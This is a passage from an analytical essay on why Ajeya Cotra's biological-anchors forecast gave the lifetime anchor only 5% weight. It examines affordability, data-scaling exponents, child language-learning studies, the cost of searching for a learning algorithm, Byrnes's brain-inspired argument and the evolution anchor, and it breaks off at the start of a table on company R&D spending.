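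A critic could go further and reject the third premise for every requirement above 1e23 FLOP, while accepting that transformative AI didn't cost less than $1 million in 2020. Cotra had "trouble swallowing" the idea that nobody would have paid that price. AlphaStar alone doesn't settle the matter, since it was trained only to play StarCraft, and the same computation might have done more on a better task. But $1 million is so little that many groups could have tried many different tasks. With only this floor, the bell-curve approximation removes at most about a fifth of the lifetime distribution, compared with Cotra's 30%. Starting from 7%, the weight would be 6% or 7% instead of 5%. Rejecting the most disputed premise almost entirely therefore raises the anchor's weight by one or two points. If the true factor was closer to two, the gain could be a few points.

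### What the absence of transformative AI in 2020 can show

Nobody disputes the fourth premise. No company had trained a transformative model by 2020, and if one had been affordable, Cotra would have expected to see at least some models with a massive economic impact. It is harder to connect this fact to the quantity she was estimating.

The 2020 compute requirement allows for two to five years of research, so a requirement of 1e25 FLOP means that a company starting in July 2020 with $100 million to spend could have had a transformative model between 2022 and 2025, not immediately. For the model to exist by the time Cotra was writing, the work would have had to start between 2015 and 2018, using the methods of those years. The transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, dates only from 2017. So even if every large company had been eager to try, some requirements well below 1e27 FLOP would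 have been consistent with what people saw in 2020.

The continuity argument partly answers this objection. By 2020, some researchers had been working on related problems for years. If a few more years of work would have been enough to make a $100 million training run transformative, one would expect their models to have been useful already, and companies to have been earning much more from them. The strength of this reply depends on how gradually useful models become transformative. Cotra doesn't estimate that, and in 2020 there was very little evidence about it.

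The update is also specific to the algorithms of its time, because better algorithms lower the requirement every year. Cotra notes that distributions for later years would put more probability on small amounts of computation, possibly including amounts below the 1e23 FLOP she had ruled out. She told Filan that she assumed less room for algorithmic improvement in the anchors that already required little computation, because she thought they were closer to the best anyone could do. Even so, a company that trained a model with 1e23 FLOP in 2030 would be testing newer algorithms than AlphaStar did.

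## The argument from how much data machines need

The affordability argument explains only part of why the lifetime anchor got 5% rather than an equal weight of 15%. Cotra's other stated reason for the weight was that a model needs many more examples to learn a task than a person needs to learn a similar skill. She thought this made the anchor hard to reconcile with what researchers knew about machine learning.

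### What the models of 2020 had trained on

Cotra's evidence came mainly from three systems. Professional StarCraft and Dota 2 players reach that level after a few years of practice, but AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI Five on 7,000 years of Dota 2. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra still considered it much less useful than a person for virtually all language-based jobs.

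Comparing AlphaStar with a professional player is a little unfair to the machine, because the player had already spent many years learning to see, plan and move. Dividing the machine's experience by a whole human lifetime of 32 years allows for this, and she presents the figures this way when she discusses the lifetime anchor. The last column of the table, calculated from her numbers, gives the computation needed to put a model through the same amount of experience if it does 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, her central guess for a transformative model.

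| System | What it learned | Experience in years | Human lifetimes | FLOP for the same experience at 1e16 per subjective second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Predicting text | 3,000 | 100 | 1e27 |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 7,000 | 200 | 2e27 |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 400,000 | 10,000 | 1e29 |

All of these figures are consistent with the lifetime anchor. A brain-sized model reading GPT-3's 1e11 subjective seconds of text would use exactly as much compute as the anchor's median before the affordability update. AlphaStar's experience would take a hundred times more compute, which is still well within the anchor's distribution, with its spread of five orders of magnitude.

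The three systems are evidence against the anchor only if a transformative model would need much more data than they did. Cotra thought it would, because the three systems were far smaller than a brain and she expected larger models to need more data.

### How the data requirement grows

Written out in full, Cotra's formula for the neural-network anchors is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The number of training examples is K × P^0.8, where K is a constant.

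Cotra treats both K and the exponent as uncertain. She uses K = 1,700 and an exponent of 0.8 in a worked example, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game in an hour, whose training she puts at 2e25 FLOP. (Her text prints 1e11 where the number of parameters belongs, but the result fits the 3e9 parameters she had assumed just before.)

For a transformative model, F is 1e16 and P is 3e14. With the shortest horizon she considers, one second, the calculation is:

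- P^0.8 is about 3.8e11.
- Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5e14 examples of one second each, or 650,000 human lifetimes.
- Multiplying by 1e16 gives about 6.5e30 FLOP.

This figure is 6,500 times the lifetime anchor's median before the affordability update and 650 times the median after it, but it is close to the short-horizon anchor's median of 1e31. If the trend holds, a brain-sized model fits the short-horizon anchor much better than the lifetime anchor, even when it can learn from every second of experience.

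The formula's constant is rough. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the formula gives about 1.7e12 examples, five or six times the number of tokens it trained on. It is safer to start from the amount of text GPT-3 trained on and use only the formula's exponent. A model with 3e14 parameters is about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3, so it would need about 1,700^0.8, or 390, times as much text. Training it on that much text would take about 4e29 FLOP, which is still 400 times the anchor's original median.

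The data objection depends almost entirely on this factor of 390. If a brain-sized model needed no more text than GPT-3 was trained on, the factor would be one and the requirement would be 1e27 FLOP.

### Two ways the anchor could still be right

Cotra describes two ways in which a training run of the lifetime anchor's size could produce transformative AI despite all this.

Cotra finds it more plausible that a much smaller model would be enough. She suggests one that uses 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, has a similar number of parameters, and learns from examples that last 1 to 10 seconds. She estimates that a mouse's brain does about 1e12 FLOP per second and a human brain a thousand times more, so this model would do at most as much processing as a mouse's brain.

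The formula gives between 1e23 and 7e25 FLOP for models of this kind, which is less than the anchor requires. A model that took 1e27 FLOP to train could run at about 1.6e13 FLOP per subjective second with a one-second horizon, or 4.5e12 with a ten-second horizon. That is 60 to 220 times less processing than a human brain does, so the anchor doesn't require a model as small as a mouse's brain.

Cotra thought it quite unlikely that so small a model would be enough, because human designs would have to be much more efficient than evolution's. She saw no strong reason to expect that, and comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts suggested the opposite. GPT-3 is also evidence against the low end of her range. It used each parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and its text works out at about three tokens per subjective second, so it ran at about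 1e12 FLOP per subjective second. It was therefore already about the size she describes, and it learned from short examples, but it was not transformative. However, it was trained on less text than the formula recommends.

Cotra was less sure that short horizons would fail than that a small model would. She thought short horizons were only somewhat unlikely to be enough. Evolution took generations to select some of the abilities that a transformative model might need, which suggests that training might need long horizons too. But several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training. She gave the short-horizon anchor 20%, so doubts about short horizons can't explain why the lifetime anchor got only 5%. Her doubts about a small model explain more of the difference.

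Astral Codex Ten argues that events have since ruled out horizons of seconds. It relies on METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By 2026, models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were doing tasks that take hours. But METR measures what a trained model can do, while H is the length of the examples it learned from. A model could learn mostly by predicting the next word and still complete tasks that take hours, in which case METR's results would be evidence that short horizons are enough.

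The second way is that within two to five years, researchers get a large model, with perhaps 1e15 parameters, to learn some transformative task from far less data than the trend suggests. For the 3e14-parameter model above, the improvement would have to be at least 400-fold to bring the training computation down to 1e27 FLOP.

Cotra thought this unlikely as well. She saw no reason why transformative tasks should need less data than other tasks, and knew of no plausible way to reduce the amount needed quickly. The standard way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to the parameters after each batch of examples. It applies the same kind of adjustment to every example, whereas a person can reason about what new information implies and change only the relevant beliefs. Researchers had used the method for decades without making it dramatically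 better at learning from little data. They might do better by building in some of what babies seem to know from birth, but she doubted this would be easy.

### What later research found about the exponent

Since 2020, most research on this has asked how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more data. The answer also gives the exponent in Cotra's formula. Training computation C is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of data. If the best size grows as C^x, the amount of data grows as C^(1−x), so

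data ∝ size^((1−x)/x)

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) lists the values of x that others found for language models. Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.73 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues, who measured it more carefully, found about 0.50 in 2022. These values convert to data exponents of 0.37 and 1. The next table applies each exponent to the brain-sized model, starting from the amount of data used to train GPT-3 and assuming the same short horizon.

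| Growth of data with model size | Exponent | Data compared with GPT-3 | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1e27 |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.37 | 16 | 2e28 |
| Cotra (2020) | 0.8 | 390 | 4e29 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 1 | 1,700 | 2e30 |

With the 2020 exponent of 0.37, the requirement is 2e28 FLOP, only twice the lifetime anchor's median after the affordability update. A forecaster who relied on that exponent alone would have had little reason to give the anchor less weight because of data. Cotra had grounds for choosing a higher exponent, since another measure in the same work gave about 0.74 and theoretical results mostly pointed to 1. The 2022 estimate also points to 1, which raises the requirement to about 2e30 FLOP, so later work on language models has strengthened her objection about data.

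The evidence is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did. Hilton and colleagues trained models of many sizes on several games and found that x was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for a set of simple video games and about 0.76 for a one-against-one version of Dota 2. These values convert to data exponents of roughly 1.5 to 0.5 for the simple games and 0.3 for Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues suggest that x might be close to 0.5 in every domain if researchers measured it carefully enough, but they consider their results inconclusive.

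Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used better-tuned settings and found x to be 0.44 in the game Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. Data therefore grew roughly as the 1.3 power of model size, measured as computation per frame of the game. They checked their laws on training runs ten times larger than those they had fitted, then used them to set up a run a hundred times larger. The largest run used only 1e19 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of AlphaStar's. In Craftax the best model size did not grow steadily with computation, and they argue that such laws don't exist for every environment.

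Hilton and colleagues also found that, except in one toy task, the best model for a given amount of computation was consistently smaller in reinforcement learning than in language modeling, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. A model of a given size therefore needs more experience when it learns from rewards, which fits the much larger figure for AlphaStar than for GPT-3. They also varied the horizon in the toy task, recognizing handwritten digits, and found that this mostly changed the constant and hardly affected the exponent. Cotra's formula likewise uses H as a multiplier, but one toy task is weak evidence that this holds for horizons of years.

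In all these studies data grows with model size, and none has an exponent near zero. This counts against the second way of saving the anchor, in which a large model learns from little data, but less against the first. If data should grow as fast as model size, the best use of 1e27 FLOP is a model much smaller than a brain, trained on much more text than GPT-3 had. The studies can't show whether that model would be transformative, because they measure how to reduce prediction errors or win games with the least compute.

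### Whether the same evidence counts twice

Cotra cited the amount of data machines need as one reason to raise the lifetime anchor's median a thousandfold, and again as a reason to give the resulting distribution a low weight.

As with the affordability update, one piece of evidence can properly both lower the anchor's weight and raise its median. Suppose that before looking at any AI system, a forecaster gives the lifetime anchor ten percentage points, four for the possibility that machines learn almost as efficiently as children and six for the possibility that they need about a thousand times as much computation. GPT-3 and AlphaStar then rule out the first possibility. The remaining six points are centered on a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation, so the weight has fallen and the median has risen. Cutting those six points again because machines need more examples than people would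 be a mistake, since they already account for it.

Cotra's explanation of the 5 percent weight comes close to counting the same evidence twice. Her example is that training a model takes much more data than teaching a person, which the anchor's higher median already allows for.

A better reason for the low weight is that larger models need more data. This justifies lowering the weight even for someone who accepts the higher median, because that median allows for 100 lifetimes of experience, while the trend implies between 39,000 and 650,000 lifetimes for a brain-sized model, depending on whether one starts from GPT-3's data or from Cotra's constant. Cotra makes this point when she introduces the anchor, just before she describes two ways it could still hold.

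It is hard to say how much lower the weight should be, partly because the anchor's distribution is wide. The formula gives 6.5e30 FLOP for a brain-sized model, which is less than one standard deviation above the original median. If the distribution were a symmetrical bell curve, about a fifth of it would lie above that figure. A model that follows the trend is therefore a possible outcome under the lifetime anchor too, though the short-horizon anchor describes it better. Lowering the lifetime weight would mostly change which anchor that outcome's probability is assigned to.

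Counting part of the data argument twice probably lowered the lifetime anchor's weight by no more than two or three points, and may not have lowered it at all, since Cotra was choosing round numbers. Starting from equal weights and applying only the affordability argument gives the anchor 11% with a factor of 1.4, or 8% with a factor of two. That is a loss of four to seven points, more than the two to four found by working back from 5%, because the same factor takes more points off a larger weight. All the other reasons together then bring it down to 5%, a loss of three to six points. Data accounts for only part of this second loss, because Cotra also doubted that a childhood was the right thing to measure.

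### Models and children since 2025

Recent studies compare models with children more directly than Cotra did, mostly by counting words. Her figure of 100 lifetimes of language for GPT-3 assumes a person who reads without pause for 32 years, and real children get much less. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that a child gets about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a range of 100 million to 1 billion for the same age. GPT-3 was trained on about 230 billion words, over 2,000 times the 100 million that *Reading Without a Reader* estimates for a 13-year-old.

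In *Reading Without a Reader*, a small model with 160 million parameters was trained on about as much text as GPT-3. Its score on a test of whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones rose from chance (48%) to 74%, and a larger model reached 81%. The study estimates that the model received roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a child, but calls the comparison only illustrative, because children also see, touch and talk with people, while models read text written for adults. The estimate also counts all the text the model had seen by the end of training, which may be more than it needed.

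Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to repeated parent reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age to the power κ. If each hour of language contributed equally to learning at every age, κ would be 1. He found values between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, a child 20 percent older has about seven times the odds of saying a given word, compared with 1.2 times if κ were 1.

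He then trained versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The comparable value for the models was about 1. Each proportional increase in data reduced the models' remaining error by a constant proportion, while children learned more from the same amount of language as they got older.

Frank suggests that children learn faster as they grow partly because their brains mature and partly because they use the language they already know to learn more. If he is right, some of a child's efficiency develops during childhood, and standard training doesn't reproduce it. His evidence is a statistical model fitted to parents' reports, and he says the mechanism needs more testing. The result supports Cotra's doubt that a model would learn as efficiently as a baby without some change in method.

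Attempts to train models on child-sized data have had mixed results. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. With more data, the models improved acceptably on tests of grammar, but on tests of meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to build language models that learn from far less text than usual. According to *Once Upon a Time*, its most promising gains have come from changes to the architecture and the training objective. Changes of this kind could let a large model beat the data trend, but the competition's results don't show that the gains would carry over to a model the size of a brain.

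The comparison with children is limited in both data and computation. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that even its pooled collection of 4.67 million words is much smaller than the tens of millions a child can hear in the early years. Models trained on such data also do far less computation than a child. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, would use about 3e17 FLOP to process 24 million words once. A child's brain does about 1e23 FLOP by age three, some 300,000 times more. These studies give a good idea of how little a small model learns from a child's share of language, but none of them gives a model both a child's data and a child's computation, which is what the literal version of the lifetime anchor describes.

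## The cost of finding the learning algorithm

A model with a child's data and computation would still lack what evolution gave the child, which includes a way of learning, a brain to do it in, and drives that make a baby watch faces and copy other people. The lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP covers the computation a brain does over 32 years, but not the computation evolution needed to find what the child inherits.

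The objection to the lifetime anchor is that AI developers don't start with the learning algorithm that evolution gave humans, so they need computation to find one as well as to train a model with it. The anchor leaves out the search, which could take far more computation than the training. Cotra estimates that all the animal brains in evolutionary history did 1e41 FLOP, which is 1e17 times the lifetime figure.

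Cotra implies this objection when she explains the 5%, though she doesn't name it. She writes that one way the anchor could be right is for researchers to "relatively easily" design a large model that learns some transformative task as efficiently as a baby. The objection is that designing such a model would not be easy.

### What a baby starts with

A baby inherits several different things, and developers would have to supply each of them in a different way.

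| What evolution supplied | Example | How developers could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An expectation that objects have edges | Build it in, or let the model learn it from extra data |
| A learning rule | The way a connection between two neurons changes with experience | Copy the brain's rule, invent one, or train a model that develops its own |
| A brain plan | Which regions connect to which, and how they mature | Design an architecture by hand, or search through many automatically |
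| Drives | What a baby attends to and finds rewarding | Write down a reward, or collect human feedback |

Missing knowledge probably takes the least computation to make up for. A model can learn what faces look like from examples, and it only has to do so once. A poor learning rule is more serious because it increases the computation needed for everything the model learns afterwards.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge it can pass on. It holds about 750 megabytes, or 6e9 bits, for the whole body, while the brain has roughly 1e15 synapses. That is about one bit for every 170,000 synapses, so the genome can't specify the strength of each connection. Whatever babies know at birth must be encoded much more compactly, and most of what they inherit is probably a learning rule, a plan for the brain's structure and some drives.

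A compact inheritance can still be hard to find. A 20-digit passcode is short, but guessing it could take 1e20 attempts. Evolution's search was easier than that because animals with slightly better brains had slightly more offspring, but we can't tell how long the search had to be from the length of the genome alone.

The drives may be the hardest part to copy. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem acquires its abilities during the animal's life, rather like a neural network. The essay also describes its author's 2016 proposal that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, or measures of error, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. If that is right, a developer who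 copied only the learning rule would have a good learner without the signals that direct what a child's brain learns.

### Where Cotra counts the search

The lifetime anchor itself includes a little of this cost. One of Cotra's four reasons for raising its median a thousandfold was that researchers might need trial and error to give a model a baby's priors, or that the model might have to catch up through extra learning. The extra learning would happen during the training run, so it belongs in the estimate. The trial and error is research, which her definition of the 2020 compute requirement excludes.

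Most of the cost is in the other anchors, and it gets there through an argument with four steps:

1. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.
2. Researchers probably can't write a learning algorithm by hand that does this.
3. Training would therefore have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning.
4. Evolution took generations to select for this ability, so each training example may need to last months or years.

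Cotra supports the first step by asking what a model trained in 2020 would have to do to double the world economy by about 2024. It could replace workers across much of the economy, but then it would have to learn on the job as they do. Or it could speed up the development of some other powerful technology by much more than tenfold. Human researchers could not keep up, so the model would have to learn new fields with very little help.

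The second step relies on the slow progress of stochastic gradient descent. Cotra thought researchers were relatively unlikely to design a replacement with close to human efficiency.

That leaves meta-learning, in which a simple, hand-written method such as gradient descent produces a model that has its own way of learning. Ordinary training adjusts a model until it performs a task well, while meta-learning adjusts it on one unfamiliar task after another until it learns new ones quickly. The hand-written method can be as inefficient as in ordinary training, because the model uses its own method once training is over.

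Cotra points out that bees, mice and crows can learn tricks their ancestors never needed, and that dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. She infers that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its attention and motivation, and the way its synapses change. The average generation probably lasted months or years. If it takes that long to see which of two brains learns better, a developer comparing two models might have to wait as long, at least in subjective time.

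She sketches what such a training run could look like. Many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, and training would favor the copies that gathered the most reward. The copies would have to think far faster than people do, or training would take too long. OpenAI had tried something like this on a very small scale, with teams of agents that played hide-and-seek and came up with strategies nobody had taught them.

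Training on long examples takes a great deal of computation. The median example is about 32 seconds long for the short-horizon anchor and about a year long, a million times longer, for the long-horizon anchor. With the same number of examples and the same computation per subjective second, the long-horizon training run takes a million times as much computation. The brain-sized model in the earlier calculation, which needed 6.5e30 FLOP with one-second examples, would need about 2e32 FLOP with 32-second examples and about 2e38 FLOP with year-long ones.

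The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, each of which codes for a large brain, and that researchers might do something similar. The evolution anchor assumes that human ingenuity saves very little computation, so finding a good learning algorithm takes about as much as natural selection used from a primitive starting point, such as a randomly connected network of a few dozen nerve cells.

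These three anchors have a combined weight of 35%. The medium-horizon anchor, with 30%, also gets much of its weight from this argument, because Cotra thought various shortcuts might shorten the horizon for meta-learning from months to hours or days. About two thirds of her total weight is therefore on anchors under which the training run includes at least part of the search for a learner.

### How good the argument for meta-learning was

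In 2020 there was very little evidence about how much computation it would take to find the learning algorithm. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but Cotra's impression was that a person could do these tasks well from the description alone, usually in under a minute. Nobody had clearly shown a model learning something that takes a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game.

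Cotra's explanation was that the models were too small and the examples too short. Her worked example, a model that learns an unfamiliar game in an hour, supports this. Training it would have cost $200 million for a skill with little commercial value, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. The absence of such a model therefore doesn't refute her argument, but it also means that nobody had tested her argument.

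The genome anchor fits the evidence less well. If the cost depended on the number of bytes in a mouse's genome instead of the number of connections in its brain, the same feat would cost about $2.25 million. Several groups had tried meta-learning without achieving it, and Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

The conclusion also depends on how much of the training has to consist of long examples. Cotra describes researchers who thought nearly all the compute would go to learning to predict what happens next, after which a model could pick up other skills with little further training. Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data would have to involve learning complex skills over months or years. If those examples last a year, 1% of them brings the average example length to nearly four days, in the medium-horizon range, and 10% brings it to more than a month,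 in the long-horizon range. Even a small share of long examples would therefore account for most of the compute.

In a third view, the amount of data shrinks steadily as the horizon grows, because skills with short horizons partly carry over to longer ones. Cotra modeled this by assigning a fraction q of the data to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew the value of q. Cotra at first favored the view that long examples dominate, but she ended up very uncertain.

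She also lists ways a model could learn long-term abilities from short examples. People can reward an action immediately if they know it will pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain them together to reach a good decision, and then learn to produce that decision directly. DeepMind used a related method to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero. A model could also learn by imitating experts.

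These shortcuts let a developer benefit from evolution's search without repeating it. A person uses an evolved brain to learn which actions lead to good results, and a model that imitates the person or learns from their approval can benefit from that judgment without the years of experience behind it. Cotra thought such tactics would need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

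### Whether the search belongs in the estimate

The 2020 compute requirement covers only the run that trains the transformative model. If researchers find a good learning algorithm by thinking, studying brains or running small experiments, none of that work counts toward the requirement. Cotra accounts for research costs separately, when she estimates how much of a project's budget is left for the final run.

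The gap between 1e24 and 1e41 FLOP therefore does not by itself refute the lifetime anchor. The compute estimate for a training run should include evolution's computation only if the run must repeat evolution's search for a learning algorithm. The lifetime anchor requires people to find a good enough algorithm some other way within a few years.

Put this way, the search objection overlaps with the one about data. Machines need far more examples than children because nobody has found a learning algorithm as good as a child's, so a forecaster who has already lowered the anchor's weight for the data objection shouldn't lower it again by the same amount for the search objection. But the search objection does add a reason to expect the gap to last. If the only known way of finding such an algorithm took hundreds of millions of generations, researchers seem less likely to close the gap in two to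 five years.

The time limit also creates a gap in the forecast. Suppose somebody discovers the brain's learning algorithm in 2035 and 1e24 FLOP is then enough. The lifetime anchor would be wrong about the 2020 requirement, even though its figure was right about the computation needed with that algorithm. Cotra's model would have to treat the discovery as algorithmic progress, which it assumes to be gradual. Going from the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP to 1e24 takes about 23 doublings in efficiency, or 46 to 70 years at one doubling every two to three years, and the model's ceiling on progress might rule it out. The model makes almost no allowance for a sudden discovery outside the lifetime anchor and the low ends of the other distributions.

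### Byrnes's case that people can find it

Byrnes argued in 2021 that a sudden discovery deserves more attention. His post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, makes four assumptions:

1. Human intelligence depends on a "secret sauce" that looks like a learning algorithm.
2. The algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just another architecture.
3. People could understand it, but nobody has worked it out yet.
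4. Somebody eventually will, and will use it to build transformative AI.

He then rejects both of Cotra's reasons for the low weight. He says the amount of data that neural networks need is irrelevant because the brain uses a different kind of algorithm, and there is no reason to expect that algorithm to follow the same trends. He also says the absence of such AI in 2020 is no evidence, because companies can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, however much money they have.

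Both replies follow from the assumptions, and the second is more useful. The affordability argument depends on companies being able to buy a transformative model if the price is low enough. If they lacked a necessary idea, a company with $100 billion was in much the same position as one with $100,000.

Byrnes also objects to the factor of a thousand between the lifetime figure and the anchor's median. Carlsmith had estimated how many FLOP a computer would need to match the brain, so Byrnes thinks the estimate already accounts for the shortcomings of human technology. He uses energy as an example. A computer doing 1e15 FLOP per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's roughly 20 watts. Multiplying by another thousand because human artifacts are generally worse than natural ones would give 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice.

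This is a good argument against using chips' energy efficiency to estimate how many FLOP a machine needs. It is weaker against Cotra's broader point that people may design worse algorithms than evolution did, and so need more FLOP for the same result. Byrnes avoids that problem by assuming that people find the brain's own algorithm.

He goes further and argues that the factor should be well below one. Some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round in a loop. A programmer who understands such a circuit can replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave, which takes far less computation than simulating every neuron. Silicon chips are also perhaps ten million times faster than brains, so they can use methods that no brain could. Once people understood the whole algorithm, they could look for similar savings throughout. The total saving would depend on how much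 of the brain has such a simple description, which nobody knows.

On these assumptions, Byrnes guesses in the 2021 post that developing the algorithm after its discovery would take three to six years. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012, to language models with over a billion parameters in 2019, but much of the existing hardware, expertise and funding would carry over this time. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, and a run ten times larger would take 140 days if the new algorithm split across chips equally well. Byrnes thinks one or two full-length runs might be enough, with smaller studies to settle the details, because GPT-3 worked well enough in a single full run.

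If the assumptions hold, he finds it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that transformative AI would arrive less than ten years after people understood the algorithm and that training it would cost less than $10 million. He says he doesn't exactly believe the assumptions himself and that the post isn't meant to defend them. In *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast, he discussed why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

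### The case against

Commenters on the 2021 post noticed that the argument depends mostly on its assumptions, and one asked why anybody should accept the last two. Byrnes replied that he was only arguing for what follows if they are true. He described the alternative as a "nightmarishly-complicated Rube-Goldberg-machine learning algorithm", which no one could design by thinking about it. Developers would then need an automated search through many possible algorithms. That search would itself require computation, and the algorithm it found might be nothing like the brain's, so the lifetime figure would be a poor estimate of how much computation that algorithm needs.

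The complexity of the brain's algorithm therefore matters a great deal. The small genome suggests that the design isn't hopelessly complicated, but its 750 megabytes are still a lot to work out. If the drives consist of many specific cost functions, researchers would have to recover each of them or find substitutes. Frank's study of vocabulary also suggests that children learn faster as they grow partly because their brains mature, so researchers who copied the brain's learning rule might need to copy its development too.

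Cotra makes a similar point about the genome anchor. An ordinary neural network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. A network with as few parameters as the genome has bytes would have to do millions per parameter. Researchers designing one would have to understand how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good without that understanding. Even then, gradient descent might not be able to search through such compact designs. She thinks it unlikely that anyone would manage this quickly with the methods of 2020.

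Timing is the bigger problem with using Byrnes's argument to raise the 5%. The lifetime anchor's weight depends on what researchers could have done within two to five years of 2020. Byrnes allows several years of engineering after the discovery of the learning algorithm and doesn't say when that discovery will come. His scenario could be quite likely over the century and still add very little to the weight.

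Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thought there was a 50% chance that the brain's efficiency came from an algorithm people could understand, and a 10% chance that, if so, somebody would discover it and make it work by 2025. Multiplying the two gives 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but a forecaster with similar views could take the brain-inspired route seriously without finding Cotra's weight too low. To get well above 5% by this route, she would have to think a breakthrough within five years was fairly likely. The small-model route from the previous section would add a little more.

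### Between a childhood and evolution

If the lifetime anchor leaves out the search for the learning algorithm and evolution searched wastefully, the right figure might lie between the lifetime and evolution anchors. The lower end is the lifetime anchor's 1e24 FLOP, and the upper end depends on how much computation evolution's search used.

Cotra's figure for evolution comes mostly from tiny animals, because they have been so numerous. She multiplied about a billion years by a population of 1e21 creatures, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's. Much of the total therefore comes from brains that had little to do with how people learn. She also lists ways in which developers could do better than natural selection, such as using smaller populations and giving clearer signals of which designs work than an animal's survival, which depends heavily on luck.

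AlphaStar suggests that engineers are already more efficient than evolution. Its training run used less computation than the world's animal brains perform in one second. If developers were only as efficient as evolution, it should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which looked something like tiny jellyfish. Cotra still didn't lower the evolution figure, partly to compensate for things she might have omitted.

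*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected the objections to that figure. Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would also require a simulated environment, a space of possible brain designs to search, and simulated bodies to connect the two. Nuño Sempere estimated that the environment would take between 5e27 and at least 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 1e41. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 1e60 FLOP. Marius Hobbhahn, by contrast, thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that the anchor deserved only 3%.

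Ahuja and Schmidt made their own estimate from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. They converted it into computation at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain and got upper limits of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. They also point out that critics often confuse the computation evolution needed with the computation people would need to reproduce its result with modern tools. Only the second bears on how much computation it takes to train a model, and it could be many orders of magnitude lower.

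Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, goes further. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he would discard the biological anchors completely because he expects a paradigm shift to shorten timelines drastically. His objection also applies to an estimate between the two biological totals, since a new way of building AI might require an amount of compute far from either.

Even if one accepts the two totals as limits, they do little to narrow the estimate. They are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and all of Cotra's medians fall between them. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 3e32 FLOP, between the short-horizon and genome medians. Roodman's two-level model, in which every step of the search needs a complete inner training run, helps explain why the limits narrow the estimate so little. If each inner run takes 1e24 FLOP, a search with N steps takes N × 1e24 FLOP,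 so the estimate depends almost entirely on N. A search of 300 million steps gives the midpoint. If researchers can find the design without any full-sized runs, only the final run is left and the lifetime figure is the relevant one.

### What the search costs AI companies

AI companies now spend much more on research than on final training runs, and their spending gives some idea of what it costs people to search for a learning algorithm. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. It based this on documents shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research computation, the cost of which was spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the charge to $2 billion. It estimated that the final runs for the models OpenAI released from spring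 2024 to spring 2025, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public, and matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later.

| Company | Computation for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
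|---|---|---|---|
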